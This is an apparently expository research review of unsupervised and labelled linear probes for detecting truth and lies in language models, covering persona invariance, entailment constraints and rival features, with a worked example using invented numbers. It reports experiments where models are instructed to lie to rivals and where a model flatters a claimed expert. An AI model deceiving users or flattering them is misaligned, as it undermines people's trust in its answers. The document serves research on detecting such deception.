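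The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, and Jayabahu did not repeat the test with equal numbers. The results therefore show that the true bit was linearly recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A shortage of data seems unlikely to have caused the low score, because it would normally push a probe towards 0.5, whereas 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in the wrong order.

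Aliasing makes reversal possible but not certain. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same value every time, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials. Which way a probe generalises depends on the model's activations and can't be determined from the labels alone.

The prompt also contained the bit, so a probe could have been reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas the corresponding probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 when the bit was in the prompt. The delay is evidence against simple copying, although the model in this version lied to rivals only some of the time.

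These probes needed labelled examples of lying, which are hard to obtain from a model that nobody has caught lying. Consistency might replace the labels. The ally and rival versions of a trial contain the same bit, so an experimenter can require the same output for both without knowing the bit. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer would violate this requirement on every pair. Jayabahu didn't test an unlabelled method of this kind. The nearest existing evidence comes from the Quirky Models benchmark and concerns transfer from one name to another.

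In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a related failure with ordinary statements in Llama-3.3-70B. They put true and false statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expected falsehoods, they labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

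They scored about as badly on a second dataset, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including both of these. This probe did not detect literal truth, since the labels reversed under the dishonest character. Still, the experiment suggests that a probe can fail in a new context because its training data covered too few contexts, even when the activations contain a direction that works in all of them.

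### Refitting the probe for each prompt

To test whether personas change a model's representation of truth, an experimenter can train a new probe for each persona or apply one fixed probe to all of them, but the two methods can give opposite answers.

Jayabahu compared refitted and frozen probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using a simpler version of the game in which the model answers with the digit itself. The model's weights stayed the same, and only the system prompt that told it to deceive rivals varied. Across 14 such prompts, probes refitted on each prompt's ally trials classified the true bit on rival trials with AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained under one reference prompt and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Under one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified that prompt's held-out ally trials perfectly.

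Under that prompt, projecting the activations onto the frozen direction still ranked the trials almost perfectly. The very low score came from refitting, which produced a different direction that fitted the ally trials equally well. The two directions gave different results only on rival trials, so the experimenter could not have detected the problem from good accuracy on ally trials.

Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu trained a probe with the bit in the prompt and applied it to the version where the model had to infer the bit, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Freezing tests whether one direction keeps its meaning, while refitting tests whether some direction works in the new setting. Persona invariance must hold for a single probe, so freezing is the relevant test, but failing it doesn't show that the information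 is gone.

### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how role-play affects a model's representation of truth. In the first, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues mainly used Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, added each possible answer in turn, and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". They then used labelled answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, to train a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

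They began with a short conversation in which the user says it is opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers. The probe, trained without such conversations, then scored false answers to new questions above true ones. To exclude directions that merely follow the expected answer, they trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation.

The researchers tested this sturdier probe in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. They took the text from other sources and replayed it as if Gemma had written the model's side. Scores for general questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, factual answers began to score below non-factual ones. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy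 fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

Further tests suggest that the scores depend on the role the model is playing. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which one was speaking. Science-fiction stories on similar themes, which the model presented as fiction, changed the scores much less. After an added exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, the scores moved partway back. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge.

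CCS was more fragile than the labelled probe. Of 100 CCS training runs, 70 produced probes that classified at least 90% of the held-out general questions correctly. After the long conversations, these probes often fell below chance even on general questions.

### Historical characters that barely move it

In the second study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the roles of 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One falsehood that Darwin would have believed is that a luminiferous aether carries light waves.

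A system prompt alone made Llama adopt the character's identity in every test. For all 15 characters, the probe's scores at layer 56 held up better for falsehoods the character believes than for falsehoods the character rejects. But this difference was small compared with the gap between true and false statements, and the believed falsehoods still scored close to the other falsehoods. Lists of biographical facts that didn't name the character had a similar but weaker effect.

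Fine-tuning produced a wider range of results. To compare methods, Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

- Training on 300 answers in character raised believed falsehoods by only 0.05 in Llama. When someone challenged the model on these claims, it defended them 14% of the time.
- A more thorough method, which first writes down the character's outlook and then trains the model on it in two stages, raised believed falsehoods by 0.20 relative to rejected ones at layer 56. This model defended its claims 62% of the time.
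- Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, raised statements that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28. Across a broader set of false claims, this model defended 56%.

For the models with changed weights, these figures come from probes refitted to each model. With the thorough method, the results depend partly on whether the probe is refitted or frozen. Both probes showed the effect on believed falsehoods. The refitted probe also gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era rejected, but the frozen probe did not confirm this. The model's behaviour supports the refitted probe to some extent, since the model denied modern truths 37.5 points more often than the original model did.

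A separate linear probe distinguished the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95% accuracy, along a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore represents what a person of a given era would endorse as another linearly readable feature, and a method without labels could find that feature instead of truth.

### Whether the two results conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

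| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statements expected to change | Answers about the conversation's own topic, often about the model itself | Historical beliefs about the world |
| Context | Several turns in which the model has already made related claims | A description of a character, biographical facts or fine-tuning |
| Token read | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | The end of a statement in the user's turn |
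| Probe training | General questions, with and without the opposite-day conversation | Plain true and false statements without a chat format |
| Sign of a change | True answers score below false ones | False statements move towards the score of true ones |

The token's position alone probably doesn't account for the difference. An activation at "Yes" in the model's own turn may carry information about whether that answer suits the speaker, and an activation on a statement quoted by the user is less likely to carry it. But when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn, their results did not change significantly.

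In questions about consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the word "you" could refer to the language model or to the character it is playing, and the right answer may differ between them. A change in score could then reflect a change in what the question means. This is less of a concern for claims about the power of chakras.

The most important difference may be what the model had already asserted. In the long conversations, the model's turns contained the relevant claims, while a prompt that describes Darwin need not mention the aether. The stories contained unusual claims but gave the model no role in which to assert them, and they had little effect. Perhaps a reversal needs both a role and earlier claims made in that role. *Truth-value judgment in language models* offers some support. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version tended more than the base model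 to treat earlier assertions as true, even where they conflicted with its own evaluation.

None of these experiments settles the question. Doing so would require having Darwin defend the aether for several turns of conversation, then testing both probes on the same statements at both positions. The findings so far are compatible, since a conversation can reverse a direction for the claims it concerns, while a bare description of a character usually doesn't.

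### When persona invariance is a fair demand

Requiring a probe to give the same output under different personas is fair when the change of persona alters only the expected answer. The statement must not be about the speaker, which rules out sentences with "I" or "you". Any opinion in the prompt should carry no evidence about the answer. To ensure this, the experimenter can choose the opinion at random, avoid describing its holder as an expert, and pair every item with both opinions. If the prompt contains a real argument, the model's judgement may properly change, and the output of a probe for that judgement should change with it.

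The model must also keep evaluating the statement while it plays the role. An experimenter can check this on questions with known answers by training one labelled probe on all the personas together and testing it on new questions under each. If the probe works under every persona, there is a single direction that satisfies the invariance requirement. If it fails under one persona but a probe fitted to that persona succeeds, the model may represent truth differently under that persona. An invariance penalty could then push an unlabelled method away from truth, as it does with some templates.

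Even where persona invariance is a fair demand, it excludes only the viewpoints that the experimenter varies. Lampinen and colleagues' second probe still reversed in the conversations about consciousness and chakras, although its training covered opposite day. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) suggests that training on a single persona is riskier still. When a probe trained on one character's preferences was applied to another's, its predictions leaned towards the first character, even after the researchers had allowed for the preferences that the two shared.

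This limit is more serious if a model represents many viewpoints. Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would have few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and each coherent set of beliefs satisfies the same consistency rules as knowledge does. Varying what Alice or Aristotle thinks does not stop a probe from finding one of the other sets.

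## Entailment, conjunction and disjunction

Entailment connects different statements, unlike the other four transformations. "Ana owns a red car" entails "Ana owns a car", so the first should never get a higher probability than the second. An experimenter can make as many such pairs as needed with conjunctions ("and" sentences) and disjunctions ("or" sentences), because "A and B" entails A, and A entails "A or B".

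### The bounds

Let a and b be the probabilities of A and B, c the probability of "A and B", and d the probability of "A or B". Either both statements are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Call the probabilities of these four cases w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄, which sum to one. Then

a = w₁ + w₂, b = w₁ + w₃, c = w₁ and d = w₁ + w₂ + w₃

Both a and b include w₁, so c can't exceed either of them. Also, a + b − 1 equals w₁ − w₄, which can't exceed c. Therefore

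max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

The same definitions give c + d = a + b, and with it the bounds for the disjunction:

max(a, b) ≤ d ≤ min(1, a + b)

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the conjunction must lie between 0.7 and 0.8 and the disjunction between 0.9 and 1. If the statements are independent, the conjunction is 0.72 and the disjunction is 0.98. The bounds are much looser when a and b are near 0.5. If both are exactly 0.5, the conjunction can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

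For a single entailment, a suitable training penalty is max(0, p(A) − p(B))². For a conjunction it is

max(0, c − min(a, b))² + max(0, a + b − 1 − c)²

In the example, an output of 0.95 for the conjunction gets a penalty of 0.15², or 0.0225, and an output of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04. The penalty is zero for any output from 0.7 to 0.8.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hänni proposed extending CCS to a probe that obeys all the rules of logical inference. One such rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and "A implies B". A, "A implies B" and "not B" therefore can't all be true, so a loss could penalise a probe that scores all three highly. A stricter version requires that a single probability distribution over the possible situations, here the four true/false combinations of A and B, could produce all the probe's outputs. Hänni's team had not run these experiments when the post appeared,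 and nobody seems to have published a probe trained on entailment without labels since.

### Fixing the sign

Replacing every output p with 1 − p doesn't change whether a probe satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules, but it turns the bounds for "and" into the bounds for "or". The table shows the effect on two conjunctions.

| Statements | A | B | "A and B" | Highest value allowed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
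| Both true | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 | None |
| Both true, outputs swapped | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| One true, one false | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | None |
| One true, one false, outputs swapped | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

The swap is easiest to detect when one statement is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues proposed taking such a pair, which the probe puts in opposite groups, and checking where the probe puts their conjunction. The conjunction is false, so its group should be the false one. The disjunction is true, so it should fall in the other group, which provides a second check.

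The sign is a single bit, so a few undisputed statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" could also determine it. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) instead adds a pretraining step to break the symmetry. Conjunctions are more useful when a probe might have the right sign on easy statements and the wrong one elsewhere, as some probes do on negated sentences. An experimenter could then use them to check the sign on each kind of statement separately, without labels.

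The words "It is the case both that" may shift the probe's score, and a large shift would put every conjunction in the same group, whether or not it is true. Comparing conjunctions only with one another avoids this, because a shift common to all of them doesn't affect the differences between their scores. Call the probe's groups X and Y. If X is the true group, only conjunctions of two X statements are true, so they should score differently from mixed conjunctions and conjunctions of two Y statements, which should score alike. If Y is the true group, conjunctions of two Y statements should instead score differently from the other two kinds.

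### Why mean subtraction gets in the way

The training penalty has the same problem, because it compares a conjunction's score with the scores of its two halves. CCS would normally remove the effect of the extra words by subtracting the mean over all conjunctions, but here this also removes part of the truth signal.

Suppose truth adds 1 to a score and falsity subtracts 1. If half the statements are true and the experimenter pairs them at random, only a quarter of the conjunctions are true, so the conjunctions' mean score is −0.5. Subtracting this mean moves true conjunctions to 1.5 and false ones to −0.5. A perfect truth probe would then always break the upper bound, because true conjunctions would score above their halves, which are at 1, and false conjunctions would score above any false half, which is at −1.

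With labels, researchers can balance true and false conjunctions directly. Bürger and colleagues made each conjunct true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half of the conjunctions were true.

Without labels, the experimenter can turn each conjunction and disjunction into a question, append "Yes" and "No", and pool the results. Since c + d = a + b, half of the pooled conjunctions and disjunctions are true if half of the original statements are. The usual mean subtraction then leaves the truth signal intact, and only a feature that combines "and" with the answer word could still interfere.

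### Rivals that satisfy the bounds

A probe that gives every text the same score satisfies every bound, so the entailment constraint has to be used with the two terms of the CCS loss, which together penalize such a probe.

A probe that prefers short sentences can also satisfy the conjunction bounds, but adding "or salmon are birds" to a sentence then lowers its score, when the score should stay the same or rise. A probe that prefers long sentences fails on conjunction instead, because adding a conjunct raises the score when it should stay the same or fall. The table gives invented scores for these rivals and two others.

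| What the probe tracks | A | B | "A and B" | "A or B" | Conjunction bounds | Disjunction bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Satisfied | Broken |
| Length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Broken | Satisfied |
| The word "or" rather than "and" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The average truth of the halves | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Broken | Broken |

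Using conjunctions and disjunctions together rules out probes that score sentences higher for being long or for being short. The lower bound for conjunctions also rules out a probe that gives short sentences confidently high scores and long ones confidently low scores. If both halves score 0.9, their conjunction must score at least 0.8, however long it is.

The equation c + d = a + b is weaker than the bounds, because the last two probes in the table satisfy it. It is convenient for eigenvalue methods, which can handle more than two versions of a statement, but it can't distinguish a probe that handles "and" correctly from one that averages the scores of the two halves.

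Plausibility is harder to exclude. A sentence is plausible, in this sense, if a model is likely to produce it, and plausibility often correlates with truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text was 0.85 for city locations and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country.

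Negation therefore exposes a probe that tracks text probability. Disjunction usually does too, because the extra words make the text less probable. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. A probe that separates the two kinds of ending is responding to something other than factual truth, and this check needs no truth labels.

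Neither test rules out the beliefs of a sensible but misinformed person, because coherent mistaken beliefs never break a bound. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. The entailment test does catch careless judgements of plausibility. For example, "The bridge collapsed after a flood" may sound more believable than "The bridge collapsed", but it can't be more probable.

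### Strict entailment and looser inference

Many entailment labels in existing inference datasets are too loose to justify requiring p(A) ≤ p(B). For example, SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs about pictures, pairs the premise "Four children are playing in some water" with the hypothesis "The children are wet". The inference is reasonable, but children in waterproof boots might stay dry.

If the hypothesis has probability r when the premise is true, the correct rule is p(hypothesis) ≥ r × p(premise). With r = 0.9 and p(premise) = 0.95, p(hypothesis) can be as low as 0.855. A model that assigned the hypothesis 0.86 would be coherent, yet its strict penalty would be 0.09², or about 0.008.

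EntailmentBank, which draws on school science questions, often combines several premises. One example concludes that New York's shortest period of daylight is in December, because New York is in the northern hemisphere and December is during the northern hemisphere's winter. The inference also relies on the unstated fact that winter days are short. Even when the premises do entail the conclusion, their uncertainties add up. If two premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the conclusion's probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.7. With ten premises at 0.9 each, that lower bound falls to zero.

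Experimenters can write strict entailments without knowing the facts. Hänni suggested limiting the tests to simple sentences, such as claims that a famous building's height lies between two numbers. "The Eiffel Tower is between 300 and 350 metres tall" entails "The Eiffel Tower is between 200 and 400 metres tall", whatever its actual height. The sentences have the same length and polarity, so these features can't explain a difference in score. A probe could still satisfy the entailment rule by preferring wide intervals. Pairs of wide intervals that don't overlap would expose a confident preference of this kind, because the two claims can't both be true.

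### Do models judge combinations correctly?

These penalties help only if the model evaluates the combined statement. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and their negations, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. CCS, the only method trained without labels, averaged 69.7% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression and 75.1% for their own method.

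These figures are low for such simple facts. A probe that classified each conjunction solely by whether its second half is true would be 79% accurate. It would be right about all the true conjunctions, which make up 50% of the set, and about those whose second half is false, which make up another 29%. The comparison is not exact, because the published averages include disjunctions, but accuracies around 70% are poor evidence that a probe's scores reflect the meaning of "and".

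The problem may lie more in the threshold than in the direction. Bürger and colleagues found that different types of statement need different thresholds, and that scores along the truth direction shrink as statements get longer. This shrinkage can also cause violations of the bounds. If a false statement scores −1 and a longer false conjunction containing it scores −0.6, the conjunction breaks the upper bound even though the probe has classified both correctly. Their method compensates by multiplying each score by the square root of the number of tokens.

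Bao and colleagues used AUROC, which avoids choosing a threshold, to test labelled probes on Llama-3.1-8B after training them on simple statements from all six topics. They counted scores above 0.5 as success, and every probe achieved this on both conjunctions and disjunctions. Disjunctions were clearly harder than conjunctions for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model may have more trouble interpreting "or".

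Here too, 0.5 is a low baseline, because the probe that judges only the second half would have an AUROC of 0.79 on these conjunctions. Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show that the model applies the logic. A probe that averages the truth of the two halves ranks statements with two true halves first, those with one next and those with none last, which is a perfect ranking for both conjunctions and disjunctions. A more informative test joins one true and one false statement with "and" and then with "or", which changes the truth value but not the average.

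More complex combinations are harder for probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues used labelled probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on single facts about cities transferred well to conjunctions of two such facts at layer 25. Probes did worse on statements that require counting. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" can be checked like a conjunction, but longer lists require an actual count. A probe trained on these two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for one trained on five-city lists. Performance began to decline at three cities, even for probes trained on lists of the same length.

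Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on expressions with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on expressions with three. The harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues could not rule out length as part of the cause.

In the five-city result, truth was readable, but along a different direction. Training with a penalty that links single facts to counts would require one direction to serve both, and might pull the probe away from the direction that works for each. Conjunctions of two simple facts are safer.

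### When the premise comes first

An entailment penalty scores the premise and the hypothesis in separate texts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* instead put both in one text, premise first, and tested how the premise affected the probe's probability for the hypothesis. The study used labelled probes and two unlabelled ones, CCS and a new variant called contrast-consistent reflection (CCR). Both unlabelled methods learned from pairs of texts, one calling the hypothesis "correct" and the other "incorrect", so they used negation but no entailment rule.

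If a premise entails a hypothesis, affirming the premise should raise the hypothesis's probability, and denying the premise should lower it or leave it unchanged. This is because the original probability is a weighted average of the hypothesis's probability if the premise is true, which is 1, and its probability if the premise is false. The table gives average probabilities for entailed hypotheses in Llama2-7b, from probes trained on texts that included the premises.

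| Dataset and probe | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, CCR | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| EntailmentBank, logistic regression with labels | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| SNLI, CCR | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| SNLI, logistic regression with labels | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Affirming the premise greatly raised the probability of the hypothesis, as it should, but denying the premise also raised it in all four cases. On SNLI, the probes typically gave "The children are wet" a higher probability after a text that said a description of children playing in water was incorrect. Some of this may be reasonable, since a wrong description of a picture can still suggest what the picture contains. The probes may also be responding to related words, whether the text affirms or denies them.

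Training without premises made CCR, the unlabelled probe, much less selective. On EntailmentBank, replacing the premise with random characters then changed its output about as much as adding the real premise did. When the training texts included premises, the random characters had a little over half the effect of the real premise.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the truth direction when it draws an inference. In Llama2-13b, they pushed the activations of premises that the text affirmed towards "false" along the probe's direction, at layers 8 to 14, and measured the score of the hypothesis that followed. Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. If the model had only copied the change from one sentence to the next, both would have become less probable.

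CCR, which uses no labels, found a direction that had a larger effect than the one found by logistic regression. But the largest average change was only about ten percentage points. Either the model also relies on information outside this direction, or the intervention was too weak to make the model treat the premise as false.

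## Choosing and testing a set of transformations: a worked example

No single transformation varies every rival feature, so an experimenter has to combine several. This example uses invented numbers and combines transformations for a probe that should learn, without labels, whether a film review is positive or negative.

Each text contains a review and Alice's opinion of the film. It ends with "The sentiment of this review is" and then "positive" or "negative". The text is true if that last word matches the review.

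### Listing the rivals and varying them

The experimenter first lists the features a probe could mistake for truth, then finds an edit that changes each one.

| Rival feature | What to vary | How to choose the variation |
|---|---|---|
| The final word | "Positive" or "negative" | Use both for every review |
| Length and style | The wording of the review | Reword each version afresh, with instructions drawn at random |
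| The surrounding text | The prompt template | Draw a template for each version |
| A stated opinion | What Alice thinks of the film | Show each opinion in half of the versions |
| The film's fame | The title and the actors' names | Draw replacements from a list |

Each edit must keep the review's sentiment and leave a text that the model can still judge. The choices must also be independent of the right answer, which they are if made with a random number generator but not if a person is asked to write an opinion that suits the review.

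The list will never be complete. For example, a review that praises a film about a massacre contains grim words, and none of these edits removes them, so the probe could still be tracking the tone of the plot.

The most prominent rival features deserve the most effort. Canavan and colleagues added one irrelevant feature at a time to pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt reported which answer a professor had given. Altering one solution's punctuation left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and altering its tense left most within 2 points. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more prominent in the model.

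Varying an opinion in the data is safer than relying on removing it afterwards. Cluster normalisation did little to counter the professor's opinion. When Laurito and colleagues tried it on Mistral-7B with Alice's opinion of film reviews, it raised CCS's accuracy from 0.56 to 0.77 but contrast-pair PCA's only from 0.68 to 0.69.

### Working out which feature leads

Suppose that, after mean subtraction, only three features remain in the difference between the two texts of a pair:

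d = sT + 1.5wW + 2oO

Here s is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, w is +1 for one style of wording and −1 for the other, and o is +1 or −1 depending on Alice's opinion. T, W and O are perpendicular unit vectors. The values of s, w and o are uncorrelated, and each is +1 and −1 equally often, so the variances are 1 for truth, 1.5² = 2.25 for wording and 2² = 4 for opinion. As with the inserted words "Banana" and "Shed", wording and opinion affect the differences only in combination with the final word.

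With one version of each review, contrast-pair PCA finds Alice's opinion. Now suppose the experimenter writes four versions of each review, such as these:

| Version | Review | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow start, but I loved the rest. | Alice thinks it is positive. |
| 2 | After a sluggish opening, the film is a pleasure. | Alice thinks it is negative. |
| 3 | It takes a while to get going, and then it's wonderful. | Alice thinks it is negative. |
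| 4 | Once past the dull beginning, this is a joy to watch. | Alice thinks it is positive. |

The experimenter averages d over the four versions and applies PCA to the averages. Truth is the same in every version, so its variance between reviews stays at 1. If each version's style is drawn independently, averaging reduces the expected variance of style between reviews from 2.25 to 2.25/4, or about 0.56. The other 1.69 is variation within reviews, which averaging removes.

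| Design | Truth | Wording | Opinion | Leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version per review | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | Opinion |
| Four versions, wording redrawn, opinion fixed for each review | 1 | 0.56 | 4 | Opinion |
| Four versions, wording and opinion both redrawn | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | Truth and opinion tie |
| Four versions, wording redrawn, each opinion shown twice | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | Truth |

Rewording alone doesn't reduce the variance due to opinion. Redrawing the opinion for each version reduces it only to 4/4 = 1, because some reviews get the same opinion three or four times by chance. Showing each opinion exactly twice makes the opinions average to zero for every review.

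Wording is harder to balance exactly. An experimenter with four fixed templates could use each one once per review, but free rewording changes style in ways nobody has listed. Using more versions reduces the variance, which is 2.25/k for k versions.

Penalizing variation within reviews widens truth's lead over wording and opinion. With equal weights and no supervision, VINC-S scores each feature by its variance between reviews minus half its variance within them. In the last design, the scores are 1 for truth, 0.56 − 0.84 = −0.28 for wording and 0 − 2 = −2 for opinion.

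### Changing one assumption at a time

Truth's lead depends on assumptions that may not hold in real data. The next table gives the variances between reviews when these assumptions are changed one at a time in the final design, where opinion stays at zero.

| Change | Truth | Wording | Leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.56 | Truth |
| 90% of the reviews are positive | 0.36 | 0.56 | Wording |
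| Rewording reverses the sentiment of 10% of versions | 0.73 | 0.56 | Truth |
| Rewording reverses the sentiment of 20% of versions | 0.52 | 0.56 | Wording |
| The model judges sentiment in only one version of four | 0.06 | 0.56 | Wording |
| The rewriting tool's style is correlated with sentiment | 1 | 0.98 | A mixture of both |

If 90% of the reviews are positive, s averages 0.8 and its variance is only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), demonstrated the problem for CCS and similar methods, and noted that a method that needs balanced answers is not truly unsupervised. Canavan and colleagues suggest using the model's own answers as rough labels to rebalance the data, but warn that those answers may be unreliable.

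Rewording can reverse the sentiment by turning a sarcastic "What a masterpiece" into sincere praise. If this happens to a share q of versions at random, the average of the truth values is pulled towards zero, and their variance between reviews becomes

(1 − 2q)² + ¼[1 − (1 − 2q)²]

Truth falls behind wording when q exceeds about 18%.

A model might judge only one version because the others are translations into a language it handles poorly. Truth then contributes 1 or −1 to that version and 0 to the other three, so the average is 0.25 or −0.25 and the variance is 0.06. Even if the model judges three of the four versions, truth only ties with wording. In the one-version case, the VINC-S penalty lowers truth's value further, to −0.03.

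The correlated style is the most deceptive problem. Suppose the experimenter uses a language model to reword the reviews, and the model writes three-quarters of the positive versions and one-quarter of the negative ones in an enthusiastic style. Truth and the averaged wording then have a covariance of 0.75, and the top component gives them almost equal weights, 0.71 and 0.70. On a single text, truth contributes 0.71 to the size of the score and wording contributes 0.70 × 1.5, or about 1.05, so wording determines the answer whenever the two disagree.

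On a single text from this tool, the probe is right 75% of the time. Averaging its scores over the four versions raises its accuracy to 99.6%, because the average is wrong only when all four have the misleading style. On a single text whose style is unrelated to its sentiment, the probe is right 50% of the time. VINC-S reduces the weight on wording, but the two contributions are still nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.82.

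### Why low loss and high accuracy are not enough

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, showed that many different probes can pass both tests. Roger used GPT-J and UnifiedQA, with only those datasets where a linear probe trained on labels was at least 90% accurate. Roger trained up to 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each new probe's direction to be perpendicular to those of all the earlier probes.

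Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 probes. The first two probes trained on all the datasets together scored 92% and 91% on UnifiedQA. Roger concluded that many perpendicular directions have low loss and high accuracy, and that it could be hard to pick out the model's beliefs among them.

In a comment on Roger's post, Burns replied that the probes may detect the same thing even if their directions differ. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, but both classify every statement the same way.

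Another of Roger's experiments seemed to support this reply. Roger removed the single direction that joins the mean activation of the true statements to that of the false ones, and both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50% accuracy, which Burns took as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. However, removing that direction gives the two groups the same mean, which usually makes a linear probe fail however many features carried the information. Other commenters made a similar point with artificial data, and Roger agreed that the effect is not specific to neural networks.

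The number of distinct features therefore remains open. To tell whether two accurate probes detect the same thing, we need texts on which the candidate features differ. In the worked example, a probe could be accurate on the tool's own texts by detecting either truth or the enthusiastic style, and only texts whose style does not match their truth would separate the two.

Roger also found that CCS can be accurate without being consistent. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, the lowest any constant output can reach. On test data, trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this because they confidently classified both answers as true or both as false. For example, outputs of 0.95 and 0.85 have a loss of 1.36, but the probe still picks the right answer if the first text is the true one.

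Burns considered accuracy more important than loss, and pointed out that a method needing no labels can be trained on the questions of interest. But nobody can measure accuracy on questions whose answers are unknown.

These experiments also produced evidence in favour of CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS was not simply using a different shortcut for each dataset.

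### Checks after training

The experimenter chose Alice's opinions, the templates and the instructions for rewording, so labels for these rival features already exist. A probe that tracks sentiment should match Alice's opinion about half the time. If a probe classifies 95% of reviews correctly when Alice is right and 65% when she is wrong, its overall accuracy is 80%, but it matches her opinion 65% of the time. The experimenter can measure this match rate without any sentiment labels.

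Scoring against rivals also prevents a wrong diagnosis. When Laurito and colleagues added Alice's opinion to the reviews, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were near chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion, and the rest had found something else. Farquhar and colleagues identified such a feature in T5-11B when they tested it on the topic questions in which Alice dislikes companies. CCS was much more accurate on texts about companies than on the others, where it was right about 60% of the time, so they inferred that the probe mostly detected whether a text was about a company.

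The baseline for these scores is a set of probes with random weights. Roger found that such probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, though Burns noted that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. Random probes should get the same advantages as trained ones. If the experimenter keeps the best of ten trained probes, the baseline should be the best of ten random probes chosen by the same rule.

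Repeating the training from different random starting points reveals instability, provided the experimenter reports every run. In Roger's experiments, ten CCS runs on a dataset where the method was accurate found roughly the same direction. Such agreement shows that training consistently leads to one direction, but that direction may still represent a rival feature rather than truth. PCA gives essentially the same result every time it is run on the same data, so to test its stability the experimenter should draw a new sample of reviews, wordings and opinions and train again.

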